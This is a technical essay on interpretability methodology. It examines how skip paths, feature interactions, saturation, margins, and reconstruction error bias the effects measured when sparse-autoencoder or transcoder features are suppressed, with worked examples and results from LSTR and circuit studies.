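The simplest equation with this behaviour contains a product of the cause and the mediator. For such a model, *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) gives the controlled direct effect of raising the cause from $x'$ to $x''$ as

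$$\beta(x'' - x') + \delta(x'' - x')\,m,$$

where $m$ is the level of the mediator, $\beta$ is the direct coefficient and $\delta$ is the strength of the interaction. Unless $\delta$ is zero, there is no single answer to how much the skip path contributes. It depends on what the features are doing at the time.

When a neuron's output saturates, the measured effect of suppression is a lower bound on what the features do by themselves, rather than an upper bound. If the output can't exceed 4, and the skip path and the features supply 3 each, suppressing the features lowers the output only from 4 to 3. The measured effect is 1, although the features alone would produce 3.

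Even the scale of measurement can create an interaction. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application of these definitions to the components of language models, expresses direct and indirect effects as proportional changes in the outcome. Suppose someone did this with the original example, using the ratio of the two answers' probabilities instead of the margin. That ratio is $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, on the actual input and 1 on the reference. It is about 20 with only the skip path and about 4.5 with only the features.

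| Scale | Total effect | Features removed from the actual input | Features added to the reference input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4.5 | 1.5 (33%) | 1.5 (33%) |
| Ratio of probabilities, proportional change | 89.0 | 69.9 (79%) | 3.5 (4%) |

Both rows describe the same model, but the features mediate a third of the effect on the additive scale and either four fifths or almost none of it on the other scale, depending on the recipe. A claim that features mediate some percentage of a behaviour means very little without the scale and the recipe.

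### The skip-only baseline

For the second ceiling, the researcher uses the actual input without a reference input, leaves the skip path running and measures how performance depends on which features are active. Let $N$ be the full set of features, and let $v(A)$ be the performance when only the features in $A$ are active. Then $v(\varnothing)$ is the skip-only baseline, and the features together add $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which is 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5 in the example.

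The notation adapts one from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, where the features are the inputs to a model and the baseline is its average prediction. The bound below is an original derivation. Suppressing a set $S$ leaves the features in $N \setminus S$ active, and it costs

$$L(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S).$$

If adding a feature never lowers $v$, then $v(N \setminus S) \geq v(\varnothing)$, because the left side has everything that the right side has and possibly more. Substituting gives

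$$L(S) \leq v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

One extra run with every feature off therefore gives an upper bound on the performance lost by suppressing any subset. Needing only one run is appealing for a dictionary of thousands of features, and a small gap between the full model and the skip-only baseline would seem to prove that no group of features matters much.

The example breaks the bound:

| Features suppressed | Margin left | Cost |
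|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0 |
| Third | 4.7 | −0.2 |
| Second | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| First and third | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| First | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| All three | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| First and second | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The first two features add 1.7 to the margin and the third subtracts 0.2, so suppressing all three lowers the margin by 1.5, less than the 1.7 from suppressing only the first two. The 1.5 is a net effect rather than a cap, so the larger 1.7 isn't a measurement error. If the dictionary instead had two features that contributed +5 and −5, suppressing both would leave the margin unchanged, but suppressing only the positive one would lower it by 5.

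The bound can hold for a given subset without full monotonicity. From the definitions, $L(S)$ stays within the cap exactly when $v(N \setminus S) \geq v(\varnothing)$, meaning that the features left on do no net harm on top of the skip path. Anyone who has run both experiments can check this directly, since the suppression experiment measures $v(N \setminus S)$. But the bound is useful only for untested subsets, and for those the condition is an assumption. The cap $v(N) - \min_A v(A)$ holds without that assumption. When contributions add, this cap is the sum of the positive ones, here 1.7. In general, finding the minimum requires searching every subset.

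Both ceilings fit into one chain if the features are off on the reference input and the total effect uses the same measure of performance:

$$L(S) \;\leq\; v(N) - v(\varnothing) \;\leq\; \text{total effect}.$$

The left inequality holds only if the net effect of the remaining features is not negative, and the right one holds only if the effect of the skip path is positive. For the first two features of the example, the three numbers are 1.7, 1.5 and 4.5, so only the right inequality holds. With a skip path of −1 and a single feature of +3, the numbers are 3, 3 and 2, so only the left inequality holds.

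### Whether adding a feature can lower performance

Covert and colleagues "generally expect" more features to raise a model's performance, but they don't guarantee it. They also define a second kind of performance, which uses the optimal model for each subset of inputs. This second kind is always monotonic, meaning that adding an input never lowers it, because the optimal model can ignore an input that doesn't help. In suppression experiments, the later layers are not retrained to ignore a feature that has become harmful, so monotonicity has to be tested empirically.

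It fails clearly in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). That study trained SAEs on an image model's activations over short clips of actions, such as someone pushing an object off a table, and then trained a linear classifier to name the action from the SAE features. With the classifier fixed, the researchers set to zero the features with the largest weights. For an SAE trained to keep its features steady from one frame to the next, accuracy changed as follows:

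| Top features suppressed | Accuracy | Accuracy with as many random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Suppressing the top 10 features caused a drop of 9.3 points, but suppressing the top 100, which include those 10, caused a drop of only 4.1. Testing only the top 100 would therefore have missed most of the effect. The paper attributes the 5.2-point recovery to interactions between features with positive and negative weights. Because the classifier is linear, each feature adds a fixed amount per unit of activation to each action's score, so opposite signs and the selection of only the highest-scoring action are enough to produce the recovery.

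A failure can even occur within one feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each feature's contribution into a part along the activations' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, and a part at right angles to it. For the 50 features whose ablation mattered most, the researchers removed each part separately, then the whole contribution, and added up the increases in prediction loss.

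| Model | Whole contribution removed | Only the part along the component | Only the part at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.898 | −0.055 | 0.959 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.862 | 0.028 | 1.961 |

In both models, removing part of the contribution did more harm than removing all of it, and the same happened in two of the other seven models. The causes seem to differ, though. In Gemma-2-9B, the effects of removing each part sum to 0.904, close to the 0.898 for removing the whole, so their opposite signs explain nearly all of the result. In Pythia-70M, removing either part alone does harm, but removing both does less harm than removing only the larger one. The parts must therefore interact, because removing the smaller part helps once the larger one is gone.

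The skip-only cap can also fail in a working language model. In the system Wang and colleagues built, removing a few of the most active features reduces accuracy more than switching off all of them.

An average over a dataset can also satisfy the condition while individual inputs violate it. If the third feature contributes −0.2 on half of all inputs and +0.4 on the other half, with the rest of the example unchanged, its average contribution is +0.1 and the average cap is 1.8. The effect of suppressing the first two features is 1.7, which is below that average. But on the inputs where the third feature contributes −0.2, the cap is 1.5, and the same effect exceeds it.

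### Margins and accuracy

Suppressing all three features in the example lowers the margin from 4.5 to 3.0, and suppressing only the first two lowers it to 2.8. The answer stays the same in both cases. If every question in a test set were like this one, suppressing any combination of the features would not change accuracy, even though together they supply a third of the margin.

If a question has margin $m$ and suppression lowers it by $L$, a right answer turns wrong only when $0 < m \leq L$. The skip-only accuracy is the share of questions on which the skip path alone gives the right answer a positive margin, however small. When the skip path is good enough, the gap between the full accuracy and the skip-only accuracy shrinks to zero, and the cap calculated from that gap is also zero, even though the features clearly have an effect.

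*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that suppressing any one of eight selected features in an image classifier had almost no effect when done only at the feature's most active location in the image. Suppressing it at every location slightly lowered the classifier's evidence, more for one feature than for the others, but never changed a prediction. The paper suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features and locations. Wide margins would also keep predictions from changing, even if the evidence were concentrated, so the unchanged predictions alone aren't enough to establish that it is spread out.

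A drop in accuracy can also overstate how much a model relies on the suppressed features. If a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, 100 of them with margins below 0.3, then suppressing features that add 0.3 to every margin lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. On the other 900 questions, whose margins might be 4 or 5, the same features supply only a small fraction of the margin. The drop in accuracy depends as much on how many questions had small margins as on what the features do.

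Reporting the margin avoids both errors if the researcher gives the mean and spread of the signed changes. The spread is needed because a mean of zero could come from features that do nothing or from features that help on half of the questions and hurt on the rest.

### Directions of error

The table compares each measured effect with what the features contribute. Where the two routes interact, "contribute" means what the features would do alone.

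| Circumstance | Measured effect is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher changes the input, and the skip path helps | Above | 4.5 measured, 1.5 through the features |
| The output needs both routes to pass a threshold | Above | 2.5 measured, 1.5 from the features alone |
| The features left on oppose the suppressed ones | Above the net worth of the whole set | 1.7 measured, 1.5 for all three features |
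| The researcher scores accuracy, and many margins are close to zero | Above | Ten points lost to features that add 0.3 to each margin |
| The replacement value inserts false information | Above | About ninefold for the median component under zero ablation, as Li and Janson found |
| The researcher changes the input, and the skip path opposes the features | Below | 2 measured, 3 through the features |
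| The output saturates | Below | 1 measured, 3 from the features alone |
| The suppressed features oppose one another | Below the worth of the helpful ones | 1.0 measured for the first and third, 1.2 from the first |
| The researcher scores accuracy, and the margins are wide | Below | No change measured, 1.5 lost from the margin |
| Later layers compensate, or duplicate features take over | Below | Little or no change measured, although the features normally do the work |

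## Networks and transcoders with a learned skip path

Wang and colleagues introduced LSTR (Latent Sparse Transcoder Reasoning), a language model built around a skip transcoder. They measured its accuracy with every feature off, with the skip path off, and with only a few features removed. Their results let us check the skip-only cap against measured accuracies and show how much the features' apparent importance depends on training.

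### How LSTR works

Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps one token at a time. LSTR replaces the written steps with a shorter series of vectors. To make training targets for these vectors, Wang and colleagues cut written reasoning into blocks of $r$ tokens, then added up and rescaled the embeddings in each block:

$$z^*_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} \sum_{j \in B_t} e_j.$$

Here $B_t$ is block number $t$ and $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$. With $r = 2$, reasoning that took 26 tokens becomes 13 vectors.

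The underlying model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It reads the question and produces a hidden state $h_0$, from which a skip transcoder computes the first reasoning vector. This vector goes back into the model where the next token's embedding would normally go, and the model produces $h_1$. The cycle repeats until the reasoning ends and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Every step uses the same formula:

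$$\hat z_{t+1} = W_{\text{skip}}\,h_t + W_{\text{dec}}\,s_t + b.$$

The vector $s_t$ holds the activations of 32,768 features, of which TopK leaves at most 128 active.

Unlike a transcoder fitted to an existing model, LSTR has no original component to reproduce. The model uses $\hat z_{t+1}$ itself, so no error term carries information around the features. Information can still bypass the features through attention, which lets later steps read the question and the earlier reasoning vectors directly.

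On the grade-school word problems in GSM8K-Aug, LSTR with $r = 2$ gets 40.2% right, using 13.2 reasoning vectors on average. Ordinary written reasoning gets 49.4% right with 25.6 tokens. CoLaR, a similar system whose reasoning vectors are dense (computed without sparse features), gets 40.1% at the same compression as LSTR.

### Masking a path and retraining without it

Wang and colleagues removed each path in two ways. They masked it in the trained model, leaving the other weights unchanged, and they trained new models without it.

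| Paths running | Accuracy after masking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Skip path and features | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Skip path only | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Features only | 0.3% | 35.3% |

Masking the skip path causes a drop of 39.9 points, compared with 5.0 for masking the features, so by this measure the skip path is about eight times as important. Retraining reverses the ranking, with a drop of 4.9 points for the skip path and 6.0 for the features.

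Both rankings are correct because masking and retraining measure different things. Masking a path measures how much the trained weights depend on it, while retraining measures how well a model of the same design can perform if it never has the path. A model trained with a path can depend on it heavily even if a model trained without it would perform about as well.

In the features-only row, masking the skip path in the finished model gives 0.3%, while retraining without it gives 35.3%. Suppose that one coordinate of the next reasoning vector should be 10, and that in the full model the skip path supplies 9 and the features supply 1. Masking the skip path leaves only the 1. The next hidden state is computed from that wrong vector, and the error can build up over 13 steps. If the skip path is absent from the start, the features can learn to supply most of the 10 themselves. The 0.3% therefore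 shows that the features in the finished model can't work alone, but it isn't evidence that sparse features are incapable of the computation.

The skip path performs about the same whether the features are masked after training or the network is trained with the skip path alone. It scores one point higher with masking, perhaps because the features helped the rest of the network learn. But the score for training with the skip path alone is an average over five runs, while the masking score comes from one trained model, so the one-point difference may be due to chance.

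Even the retraining results depend on how much reasoning each vector has to represent. With $r = 5$, the full model gets 29.5%, the model without a skip path 27.5% and the model without features 20.7%. Leaving out the features now lowers the result by 8.8 points, and leaving out the skip path lowers it by only 2.0. A linear map may be worse at predicting five tokens of reasoning than two, which would leave more for the features to predict.

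The skip path doesn't always help. On MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, the retrained model without a skip path gets 92.8% at $r = 2$, compared with 90.5% for the full model.

### Ten features and all 128

Wang and colleagues also removed only the most active features and recorded how much accuracy fell on GSM8K-Aug:

| Most active features removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points |
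| 3 | 11.8 points |
| 5 | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 16.5 points |

Removing random features did much less damage, as did comparable removals in dense models. The strength of the random control depends on which features it samples from. Only 128 of the 32,768 features are active at any step, so a random set of ten from the whole dictionary would include an active one only about 1 time in 25. Sampling from the active features would be a much harder test.

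The losses in the table are hard to reconcile with the masking test. Suppressing the top ten features appears to lower accuracy by 16.5 points, but switching off the whole sparse path, which includes those ten, lowers it by only 5.0. If both tests started from 40.2%, accuracy is 35.2% with no features and 23.7% with every feature except the top ten. The remaining features would then lower accuracy by a net 11.5 points, and the skip-only cap fails in that situation.

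The masking test started from 40.2%, which matches the $r = 2$ model's accuracy on GSM8K-Aug, but the feature removals may not have. Wang and colleagues give neither a baseline nor a compression ratio for the removals. If they used the $r = 5$ model, a loss of 16.5 points would take its accuracy from 29.5% to 13.0%, and the 5.0 would come from a different model.

The test questions may also differ. The control results are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be with 300 questions, but the four losses in the table are not. Chance alone probably can't explain the gap, because even with 300 questions the standard error of an accuracy is less than three points.

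Whether the freed slots are refilled is also unspecified. If the features are removed before the TopK selection, those ranked 129th to 138th replace them. This seems unlikely to account for much of the loss, since TopK ranks features by activation and the replacements are weaker than any already selected.

Suppose the model and the questions are the same. No experiment has tested why removing ten features would do more damage than removing all of them, so the explanations below are inferences.

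Features may partly cancel one another, as in the earlier margin example. Training rewards the features for having the right sum, so a strong feature can overshoot and weaker ones can correct it. Removing only the strong feature leaves the corrections in place, which can do more harm than removing every feature.

Removing the whole sparse path may also disrupt the model less than removing part of it. LSTR's training pushes the skip path's output towards the target by itself, so the skip-only vector should be close to what the model normally processes. Training doesn't do this for a vector that lacks only its ten strongest features. Repeating the edit at every step would widen the difference.

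Another result from Wang and colleagues is consistent with both explanations. They trained a model with a limit of 128 active features, then lowered the limit at test time, which drops the weakest features first. Accuracy fell smoothly as they did so. If the trend continues down to zero features, removing features from the weakest up never lowers accuracy by more than the 5.0 points lost when all of them are removed. The larger loss would then occur only when strong features are removed while the weak ones stay on. Cancellation would produce this pattern, and it seems the likelier cause if the baselines do match.

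*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a loosely parallel result for a transcoder fitted to a frozen model. They trained a skip transcoder on one MLP of Pythia-160M, then replaced some of the transcoder's feature activations with guesses that another language model made from written descriptions of the features. When they chose the features at random, the replacement raised the prediction loss more than setting the MLP's whole output to zero. However, their edit inserted wrong values, while the LSTR test removed features.

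### Averaging over both orders of removal

The masking results give two values for the features. They add 5.0 points when the skip path is running and 0.3 when it isn't, if accuracy with both paths masked is 0%. The skip path adds 39.9 points when the features are running and 35.2 when they are not. Averaging over the two orders in which a researcher could remove the paths gives

$$\text{features} = \frac{5.0 + 0.3}{2} = 2.65, \qquad \text{skip path} = \frac{39.9 + 35.2}{2} = 37.55.$$

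These averages are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors. They add up to 40.2 points, unlike the drops in accuracy of 5.0 and 39.9 points from removing each part separately. On this measure, the features account for about 7% of the accuracy.

The 0% score with both paths masked is an assumption. Every reasoning vector would then be the constant $b$, but the model could still attend to the question and might get some answers right. iCoT, a different system in Wang and colleagues' comparison, gets 19.8% without any reasoning vectors, though it was trained to work without them. If LSTR scored $u$ percent with both paths masked, the features' average would be $(5.3 - u)/2$, which is 1.65 points when $u$ is 2 and negative when $u$ is above 5.3.

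The averaging also hides the interaction between the two paths. The skip path alone gives 35.2 points and the features alone give 0.3, which leaves 4.7 that appear only when both are running. The Shapley calculation gives half of those points to each path, which is fair in a formal sense but does not measure what either path does.

### How training raises the skip-only baseline

LSTR's skip-only accuracy is high partly because Wang and colleagues trained for it. The part of their loss that concerns the reasoning vectors is

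$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z_{t+1} - z^*_{t+1}\|^2}{\text{Var}(z^*_{t+1})}}_{\text{both paths together}} + \lambda_s \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_{\text{skip}}h_t + b - z^*_{t+1}\|^2}_{\text{skip path alone}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}.$$

The last term trains rarely used features on whatever error remains, so it also shapes the features around what the skip path leaves over.

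The middle term matters most for attribution. If the features were flexible enough to supply anything the skip path leaves out, the first term could reach zero for any $W_{\text{skip}}$, so it would not determine how the work is divided between them. Adding the middle term, with any positive weight, would make the loss lowest for the $W_{\text{skip}}$ that best predicts the target by itself, leaving the features to supply only the remainder. Real features are less flexible, with 128 active at a time, but the middle term still favours a skip path that predicts the target well on its own.

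Training also changes the hidden states. Wang and colleagues froze the Llama model's original weights but trained small adapter matrices alongside them. The adapters can learn to arrange $h_t$ so that a linear map can read off the next reasoning vector. In that case, the network's earlier layers do the nonlinear computation, and the skip path only passes on the result. An accuracy of 35.2% with no features is therefore not evidence that the reasoning is mostly linear.

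Lowering $\lambda_s$ would probably make the skip path worse on its own and suppressing the features more damaging, perhaps with little change in the full model's accuracy. The extreme case is the model retrained without a skip path, whose features carry everything that the formula computes from $h_t$. It scores less than five points below the full model.

A skip path also changes how the model uses its features. Wang and colleagues counted how often each feature was active and measured the imbalance with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all features are active equally often and close to 1 when a few account for most of the activity. It was about 0.93 in the full model and 0.71 in the model without a skip path. They interpret the higher figure as specialisation, with the skip path handling the predictable part of each step. It could also mean that a small group of features is active at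 most steps. Removing one of those features would disturb nearly every step, which might contribute to the large effect of removing the top ten.

### Skip transcoders fitted to frozen models

Most skip transcoders are trained on an existing model whose weights stay fixed. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found that adding the skip path lowered the reconstruction loss without making the features less interpretable. They also found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than those of SAEs trained on the same model and data. The lower loss means that the two paths together imitate the MLP more closely, but it doesn't show how much each path contributes to the improvement.

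Paulo and Belrose's experiment gives an idea of how much these dictionaries cost the model. They trained the skip transcoder on squared error alone, without an extra term like LSTR's, and allowed 32 active features. They also trained an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer, with the same settings but no skip path. Each dictionary then took the place of what it imitates:

- With the skip transcoder in place of the MLP, the model's loss rose to that of an early version of Pythia-160M, one that had seen only 25% of the training data.
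- With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the residual stream, the loss was close to that of a version that had seen only 10%.

The SAE does worse, but its task is harder. It has to reconstruct the whole residual stream from 32 features, including everything earlier layers added. The transcoder replaces only one MLP's update and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

Adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$, the conversion that Paulo and colleagues point out, makes the two comparable. The new target is $x' = x + \text{MLP}(x)$ and the new prediction is $\hat x' = x + \text{SkipTC}(x)$, so the error is

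$$x' - \hat x' = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{SkipTC}(x).$$

The error vector is the same as before, but it is much smaller relative to the target because the target now includes $x$. Suppose the MLP's output has variance 1, with 0.4 from the features, 0.3 from the learned skip path and 0.3 from the error. Let $x$ have variance 9, and treat all the parts as uncorrelated.

| Share of the target's variance | Transcoder for the MLP | Transcoder for the residual stream |
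|---|---|---|
| Features | 40% | 4% |
| Skip path | 30% | 93% |
| Reconstruction error | 30% | 3% |

The features' share falls from 40% to 4% although the features themselves are unchanged. Suppressing them also has the same effect on the model under both descriptions, because the stream continues as $x + W_{\text{skip}}x + b$ plus any error the researcher keeps. A percentage of explained variance therefore means little unless the researcher names the target.

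The transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, read the stream after a normalisation step. This complicates the identity trick, because the identity matrix would have to act on the unnormalised stream for the sum to reproduce $x$.

### The same function with different divisions

Adding the identity matrix changes only the description. Moving linear work between the skip path and the features also changes what suppression does, and it can leave the transcoder's output exactly the same. Take a component with one input and one output:

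$$y = 2x + \text{ReLU}(x - 3).$$

A feature can represent half of a straight line, and two features can represent a whole one, because $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$. So all three transcoders below compute $y$ exactly for every $x$. At $x = 5$, the output is 12.

| Skip path | Features | Skip path at $x = 5$ | Features at $x = 5$ | Change when all features are off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | $\text{ReLU}(x-3)$ | 10 | 2 | −2 |
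| None | $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x) + \text{ReLU}(x-3)$ | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| $3x$ | $-\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) + \text{ReLU}(x-3)$ | 15 | −3 | +3 |

Depending on the transcoder, the features supply a sixth of the output, all of it, or a negative amount. All three transcoders have zero reconstruction error, so no reconstruction test can distinguish between them. Each suppression experiment also accurately measures what happens when its transcoder's features are set to zero.

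The same construction works for vectors. A matrix $M$ of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ simpler pieces, each of which reads the input along a direction $u_j$ and writes along a vector $v_j$:

$$Mx = \sum_{j=1}^{r} v_j\,\big[\text{ReLU}(u_j \cdot x) - \text{ReLU}(-u_j \cdot x)\big].$$

Subtracting $M$ from $W_{\text{skip}}$ and adding these $2r$ features to the dictionary leaves every output unchanged. About half of the new features are active on any input, so the exact version has up to $r$ more active features per input.

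Sparsity therefore limits how much linear work the features can take over exactly. It also gives training a reason to leave that work to the skip path. The loss that Dunefsky and colleagues used for plain transcoders is

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|f(x)\|_1,$$

where the second term adds up the feature activations. If a researcher adds a skip path to this transcoder, its output incurs no penalty. In the example, the transcoder with $2x$ in the skip path has a feature activation of 2 at $x = 5$, while the one with no skip path needs activations of 5 and 2 if the factors of 2 are in the decoder. Both have zero error, so training would favour the skip path. A TopK transcoder has no penalty, but linear work would use up some of its limited slots.

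LSTR shows that the limit on exact transfer may matter little for behaviour. Its skip matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, and 128 active features could not reproduce a general matrix of that size. Yet the retrained model without a skip path reaches 35.3%, so an approximate transfer was enough for most of the answers the full model gets right.

There is a firmer limit on how much can move from the features to the skip path. A feature that is active on every input is linear apart from a constant, so the skip path and $b$ can absorb it completely. A feature that is active only sometimes has a threshold, which no linear map can reproduce over the whole range of inputs. For the transcoder to be exact, the features must supply at least this part. What counts as nonlinear work depends partly on the data, however, because a narrow set of inputs may never cross the threshold. If $x$ is always above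 3, the example reduces to $y = 3x - 3$, which a skip path with a constant can compute without any features.

McDougall and colleagues defend giving the linear part to the skip path. A concept may already be in the stream before an MLP, and the MLP may only rotate or rescale it. They argue that a learned linear map represents this more faithfully than new features would, and leaves the features to represent what is new or nonlinear. This convention is reasonable and removes some of the arbitrariness in the table. It also means that suppressing a layer's features won't remove a concept that the skip path carries through, even when the MLP's own output contains it. Their suite includes transcoders with and without a skip path for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so researchers could measure how much suppression results differ between the two.

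Transcoders with the same architecture can learn different dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, some 9,800 were stable, and these made up 29.6% of all feature activations. In dictionaries of a million features, about 22,000 were stable and made up 13.7%, so at both sizes most activations came from features with no close match in the other transcoder.

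Shabalin and Piotrowski also changed which features the transcoder learned by changing its starting weights. When the encoder started from the directions of the MLP's own neurons, 92% of the features ended up roughly aligned with a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Training reached the same loss from both starts. This too shows that reconstruction loss doesn't determine which features a transcoder learns, though it doesn't address how computation is divided between the features and a skip path.

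In a separate test, they kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a linear correction to their combined output. Adding a skip path from the layer's input reduced the unexplained variance but did not bring the model's predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. At least in that test, the part of the MLP's output that the skip path accounted for made no measurable difference to the model's predictions.

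## What passes through the reconstruction error

A learned skip path is a matrix that researchers can inspect, but the reconstruction error has no weights of its own and is a different vector at every token. Researchers often add the error back when they suppress a feature, because a network that runs on reconstructions alone predicts text worse.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and measured how much the prediction loss rose when they replaced one activation at a time with its reconstruction. The last column rescales that rise so that 100% means the loss is the same as with the original activation, and 0% means it is the same as with the activation set to zero.

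| Activation replaced | Variance left in the error | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 1 | 13% | 0.03 | 94% |
| MLP output, layer 1 | 15% | 0.06 | 95% |
| Residual stream, layer 1 | 15% | 0.45 | 95% |
| Attention output, layer 3 | 11% | 0.03 | 93% |
| MLP output, layer 3 | 12% | 0.12 | 94% |
| Residual stream, layer 3 | 4% | 0.58 | 95% |

The smallest reconstruction error in the table causes the largest rise in loss. The SAE explains 96% of the variance, but the loss still rises by 0.58, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 0.56 on a typical prediction. This rise looks small in the last column because it is compared with the much larger rise from zeroing the residual stream.

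Adding the error back avoids the damage, but it also puts back whatever part of a concept the dictionary missed.

### A concept split between features and error

Suppose an activation extends 5 units along a concept's direction. The concept's features capture 3.5 of these units, and the reconstruction error holds the other 1.5. A later layer detects the concept whenever the activation extends at least 1 unit in that direction. Suppressing the features leaves 1.5 units, so the layer still detects the concept and the output doesn't change. The researcher therefore measures an effect of zero, even though the features carry 70% of the concept.

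With the same split, a later layer that needs more of the concept gives a different result:

| Strength the later layer needs | Features suppressed (1.5 left) | Error removed (3.5 left) | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | No change | Concept lost |
| 2 | Concept lost | No change | Concept lost |
| 4 | Concept lost | Concept lost | Concept lost |

A researcher who removed the features and the error separately would conclude that neither matters if the later layer needs only 1, and that both are essential if it needs 4. The dictionary is identical in every row, so no measure of reconstruction quality can predict which row applies.

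A dictionary can miss part of a concept even when it has exactly the right feature. Take an SAE whose training penalises large activations, and a concept of strength $a$ that lies along one feature's unit-length direction. Training then favours the activation $f$ that minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $a = 5$ and $\lambda = 3$, the feature's activation is 3.5, and the missing 1.5 remains in the error, in the same direction as the feature. SAEs that keep only the strongest activations don't have this problem, but they can still miss part of a concept spread over several features if the weakest of those features fall below the cutoff.

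### Errors as nodes in a circuit

Marks and colleagues include the reconstruction error in the circuit alongside the features. They treat the network as a graph in which each node is either one feature's activation at one token or the whole error vector at one token. They score nodes by counterfactual ablation, using pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". An error node with a large score on these pairs must contain information about grammatical number.

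They estimate the scores of all the nodes at once from gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output measure $m$ with respect to the activation, and let a prime mark the value on the second input. In the simplest version, the estimates are

$$\text{feature } i: \;\; (g \cdot d_i)(f_i' - f_i) \qquad\qquad \text{error}: \;\; g \cdot (e' - e).$$

In their experiments, Marks and colleagues use a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. In both versions, a feature's score measures the effect of a single direction, while an error's score sums the effects of every direction in the error. We therefore can't tell from a large error score which direction matters, and an error score near zero may be the sum of two large effects that cancel.

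Marks and colleagues treat the reconstruction error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients. If the program instead defined the error as $h$ minus the current reconstruction, lowering a feature's activation by 1 would add exactly $d_i$ to the error. The reconstruction and error would still sum to $h$, so every feature would appear to have no effect.

They tested the resulting circuits on subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Their score for a circuit $C$ is its faithfulness,

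$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the average result with every node outside the circuit fixed at its mean, $m(M)$ is the result for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every node fixed at its mean. About 100 nodes were enough to account for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for Gemma-2-2B. Some of those nodes were errors, though, and a single error node has as many dimensions as the activation itself. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test with error nodes removed.

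Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted both models and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. Removing only the MLP and attention-layer errors did less harm. The losses in the Pythia table show the same pattern. This is expected, since an MLP's error comes from reconstructing a single update, while a residual-stream error comes from reconstructing everything written at that token so far.

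In an earlier version of the work, Marks and colleagues reported that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from qualitatively better SAEs, and they suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. For anyone who wants to suppress features, this measure would be more relevant than explained variance.

### Suppressing features with every error in place

Marks and colleagues found that ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. Suppressing features would have done little if the errors held enough of the subject's number for the model to choose the verb. Eliminating performance by ablating neurons instead took hundreds of ablations in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

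Agreement therefore looks like the bottom row of the example, where the later layer depends on both the features and the error. The evidence that it depends on the error is weaker, however. Ablating a few features is a narrow intervention, but removing every residual-stream error damages the model in general, so some of the lost performance may be unrelated to the subject's number.

Another of their experiments is a harder test of the error. They trained a classifier on Gemma-2-2B's activations to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. They then judged 43 of the 46 features in the classifier's circuit irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

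| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| 43 random features ablated | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| 43 chosen features ablated | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Chosen features ablated, then retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% |

Chance is 50% in both columns. The retrained classifier is the most informative case. It learned from the same biased biographies, so any gender information left in the activations, including in the errors, would have helped it predict the labels. Its accuracy on gender was still close to chance, so it made little use of any gender information in the errors. The errors may nevertheless contain some, since profession predicted the training labels just as well and may have been easier to learn from.

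### What the error might contain

A preliminary follow-up on Gemma-2-2B looked for the part of the agreement circuit that depends on the errors. The experimenters fixed the residual-stream errors at their means at the last token before the verb, in every layer except the last two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then kept the errors ablated and restored some of the later features to their values in the intact model.

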